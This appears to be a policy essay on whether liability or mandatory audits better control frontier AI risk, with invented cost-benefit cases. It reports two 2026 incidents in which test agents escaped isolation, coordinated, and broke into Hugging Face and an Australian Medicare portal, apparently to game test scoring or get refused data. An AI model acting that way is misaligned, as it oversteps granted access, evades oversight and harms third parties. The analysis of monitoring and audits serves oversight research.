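Even a skilled and independent audit costs money and may delay a useful model, so it has to do better than repairing harm after it happens. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that help decide whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better. A law that makes developers undergo audits and act on the results is a safety rule in this sense.

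### Shavell's four factors

One factor is who knows more about the risk. Liability works better when a company understands its product better than any official, because the company can choose its own precautions and pays if it chooses badly. Frontier developers know far more than officials about their own models. But information inside a large company may not reach the people who need it, and sometimes neither the developer nor the government knows what a new model might do.

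For repair to work, the company must also be able to pay. A developer with $200 billion in assets could pay for the damage from a $1 billion cyberattack, but not from a severe pandemic. A small company that published a dangerous model's weights might be unable to pay for either.

A company that expects to escape a lawsuit has less reason to be careful, even if it could pay the damages. Victims of an AI system may not notice the harm, know whose model caused it, or be able to prove that a criminal needed the model's help, all problems that rarely arise with car crashes.

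The last factor is administrative cost. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors must check every company, including those that would never cause one. This usually favours liability, but it matters less for frontier AI because there are few developers. One large lawsuit could cost more than a year of AAL-2 audits for all of them. The balance would be different if audits were required of thousands of small firms.

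A developer has less reason to take precautions if it couldn't pay for the full harm or might escape suit. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a harm of size H by d. Society gains from the precaution if d × H is more than C. If the developer has assets of A, and victims would sue and win with probability s, the developer gains only if s × d × (the smaller of H and A) is more than C. Liability therefore gives the developer the right incentive when s is close to 1 and A is larger than H. The figures in the two cases below are invented.

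### Illustrative case: a harm the developer can pay for

A $6 million improvement in monitoring would cut the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. It would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so society would gain $4 million.

If a solvent developer expects victims to sue and win every time, a $6 million improvement saves it $10 million in damages, so it makes the improvement without an official asking. If suits succeed only 30% of the time, the improvement saves it $3 million on average, so it accepts the risk instead. It would make the improvement only if suits succeeded more than 60% of the time.

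An audit that was certain to force this improvement would gain society only $4 million, so it would not be worth $10 million. Making lawsuits succeed more often could be cheaper, for example by requiring developers to report incidents and keep records that victims can use in court. Courts could also raise damages. If victims won 30% of the time, an award of about 3.3 times the harm would restore the developer's full incentive to make the improvement. A $10 million audit could still be worthwhile if it covered several precautions at once, since forcing three improvements like this one would gain $12 million.

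### Illustrative case: a harm the developer cannot pay for

A $100 million security improvement would cut the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. That is worth $200 million to society on average, twice what it costs. But a developer with $200 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so even if victims were certain to sue and win, the improvement would save it only $20 million on average, and it does not make the improvement.

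Suppose a $10 million audit would force the developer to make the improvement with probability q. Society's average gain from the audit is q × $100 million − $10 million, so the audit is worth its cost only if q exceeds 10%. If q is 50%, the average gain is $40 million.

The probability q depends on both the auditor finding the weakness and someone making the developer fix it. If the auditor has a 40% chance of finding the weakness, and half of such findings lead to a repair, q is 20% and the audit gains $10 million. If only one finding in five leads to a repair, q is 8% and the audit loses $2 million. If the audit also had a 5% chance of wrongly forcing a useless precaution that cost $100 million, q would have to exceed 15% for the audit to produce a net gain.

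The result also assumes that the improvement cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, a figure nobody can measure. If it cut the risk by less than 1 in 20,000, it would cost more than it was worth, and an audit that forced it would make society poorer. If it cut the risk by more than 1 in 2,000, a developer sure of losing in court would make the improvement without an audit. An audit helps only between these two values. If victims won only 30% of the time, the upper limit would rise to about 1 in 600, so audits would help over a wider range.

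### What the sums leave out

Both cases assume that money can compensate for any harm. A court can award money to a dead patient's family, but it cannot compensate the patient, so even a developer that pays every award in full may pay too little for the deaths it causes. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* examines this problem for risks that victims can also reduce, as hospitals can by keeping offline records. It finds that relying only on negligence law is inefficient when death or serious injury makes compensation incomplete, and that the best policy may combine liability with safety rules.

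These calculations also leave out the benefits people lose while they wait for a model. Suppose the model in the second case would bring its users $600 million of benefits a year, and the audit delayed it by a month. The delay would cost $50 million, and the audit would be worthwhile only if q exceeded 60%. Auditing the model while the developer was still training it would avoid much of this cost.

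The calculation also omits factors that favour audits. A developer that expects an audit may fix a weakness before the auditor arrives, and q should include those repairs. The calculation also treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $2 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million, but many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster from which their society might never recover.

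### Why safety rules and liability can work better together

Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and companies facing liability take too little care because they may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Shavell concludes that using both is generally better for society.

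Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1990) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. A company that cannot predict how much care a court will demand in a negligence case may take too much or too little. A safety standard can correct this. Kolstad and colleagues also find that, when combined with liability, the standard should be lower than if government relied on it alone. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) add a mild assumption that completes the argument.

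A third invented case shows why a lower standard can be enough. Two developers each spend $2 million on monitoring, and each could spend another $4 million to cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost $1 billion at the first company and $100 million at the second, so the improvement is worth $10 million at the first and $1 million at the second.

Officials cannot tell the two companies apart, so they must set one standard for both. If they had no other tool, they should require the improvement. Society would gain $6 million at the first company and lose $3 million at the second, for a net gain of $3 million. But if victims could always sue and win, officials could require only the basic $2 million of monitoring. The first company would still make the improvement to avoid paying damages, but the second would not, so society would gain the full $6 million.

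A modest standard is enough only if liability gives developers sufficient reason to exceed it. If suits succeeded 30% of the time, the first company would save only $3 million by spending $4 million, so officials would do better to set the higher standard. They would also do better to set the higher standard for a $2 trillion catastrophe, because liability gives a developer so little reason to do more than the standard requires. A modest standard backed by lawsuits is sensible for ordinary accidents, but the rules against catastrophes have to be nearly as strict as they would be without lawsuits.

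If passing an audit protected a developer from being sued, the developer would have little reason to take precautions beyond those the auditor checks, so an audit should not give that protection. California's SB 813, which treats an audit as evidence but not as a complete defence, fits this reasoning fairly well.

### Two incidents that tested after-the-fact remedies

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing or training broke into the systems of Hugging Face and of the Australian government. Neither incident caused as much harm as the invented cases, but both show how quickly people discover such harm and what happens to the company responsible.

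| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in began | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | 11 September, when staff read OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July, after 8 days | 11 August, after 54 days |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July, after about 10 days | 10 September, after 84 days |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Agents that should have worked alone found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

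Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of its credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

OpenAI was slower to realise what had happened. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. If OpenAI had not investigated, Hugging Face might have known that an AI system had attacked it, but not whom to sue.

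OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that led to the company's investigation. One team noticed such behaviour in late May. But when another problem led OpenAI to open a security investigation on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not understand that agents had been communicating. OpenAI fixed what it had found and restarted the tests. Within days, the agents attacked Hugging Face.

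OpenAI led the main investigation, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate separately. The three took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI, where they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They also received about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

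OpenAI set the period Wijk and colleagues could study and could remove any non-public information from their report, though they could say whether it had removed anything important. They could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for repair. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data. Wijk and colleagues could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why OpenAI's training had produced this behaviour.

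The investigators also had so much evidence that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They checked what they could, but could not rule out that it had misled them. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire basic audit, so a thorough investigation afterwards is not necessarily cheaper than an audit beforehand.

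OpenAI's public accounts of the attack do not mention any payment to Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) offered help with the investigation and access to its models to strengthen Hugging Face's defences. California's lawsuit seeks a penalty, but no court has ruled on it, so the attack has not yet shown whether liability can make a developer pay.

OpenAI nevertheless changed a lot before California sued. It shut down the model responsible, delayed some of its training and isolated its tests more strictly. It now requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also found that in this test its models were over 100 times less likely to attack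 the systems around them when it used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The company evidently had strong reasons to act without a court order, including its reputation and the danger to its own systems, but it acted only after an attack that happened to do limited damage.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test when an Australian government website refused it some of the data it wanted. The agent then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

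TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. The company was reviewing billions of past test and training runs at the time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI waited another 30 days to tell the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company spent that time "validating and investigating the facts".

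The government was slow as well. OpenAI emailed its warning to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived. These details became public in November because a senator had asked for the documents.

The government ordered a rapid review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the prime minister's department ran it with five other public bodies, including Services Australia, whose systems had not detected the intrusion. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so outsiders cannot judge how much OpenAI showed the reviewers. The Hugging Face investigation, though limited, gave the public much more information about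 how the agents had behaved.

A court would have had little to compensate after the Medicare hack, since the agent took no personal information and the main loss was public employees' time. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and created an Australian task force, and there is no sign that it paid anything.

OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty for the incident. Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, and the deputy prime minister said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A crime would probably have been hard to prove anyway, since most computer offences require a person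 who meant to break in.

The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an AI review, which include considering an offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties". The regulator would also evaluate models independently. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider compulsory incident reports, and that they set no deadline or starting date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

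According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, AI companies in Australia currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. This makes Shavell's concern that injurers can escape suit especially serious. The government had not noticed the break-in, so if OpenAI had not disclosed it, nobody else might ever have known.

A duty to report would help, but, like liability, it could discourage companies from looking for problems. Australia expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties. That seems reasonable if it applies only to fines. Victims should still be able to claim compensation, because otherwise a company could avoid paying for harm by reporting it promptly.

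OpenAI has already become faster at reporting unauthorised access. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models during tests and gets an alert if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

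### What could an earlier audit have caught?

Any answer is a judgement, because nobody can test what would have happened that summer with an auditor present. An audit in early June could probably have found two of the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. An auditor who asked for a list of unmonitored tests would have seen the gap. By interviewing staff, the auditor might also have heard about the agents' behaviour in late May and asked why nobody had told the leaders of the security team.

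An auditor might also have questioned the test itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. She could have recommended removing impossible tasks, or rewarding models for saying that a task could not be done. But it is easier now to see why this mattered than it would have been in June.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved those monitors with knowledge of the attack, and the system it had in June might not have done as well. An auditor would probably not have found the flaws the agents used in the software, some of which were unknown even to its makers.

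The kind of audit would have mattered a great deal. A review before release could have missed the main model, because OpenAI never intended to release it. In a short AAL-1 audit, the auditor might have accepted a true statement that OpenAI monitored many of its training runs, without asking about the rest. An AAL-2 audit or an embedded evaluator would have had a much better chance of finding the problem. OpenAI would still have had to act on an auditor's warning, and its own staff's observations in May had not been enough to stop the tests.

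An audit would have been less likely to prevent the Medicare break-in. An auditor could not have searched billions of runs for one agent's visit to an Australian website, but could have asked whether OpenAI would notice if an agent entered someone else's system, how long that would take, and whom the company would call. The answers might have cut the 84-day delay to a few days, at little cost.

A check on the victim's side might have done more. After OpenAI's email, penetration testers helped Services Australia confirm the flaw in its portal. If the agency had asked them to examine the portal before June, they might have found the flaw first, and the repair would have kept out human attackers too.
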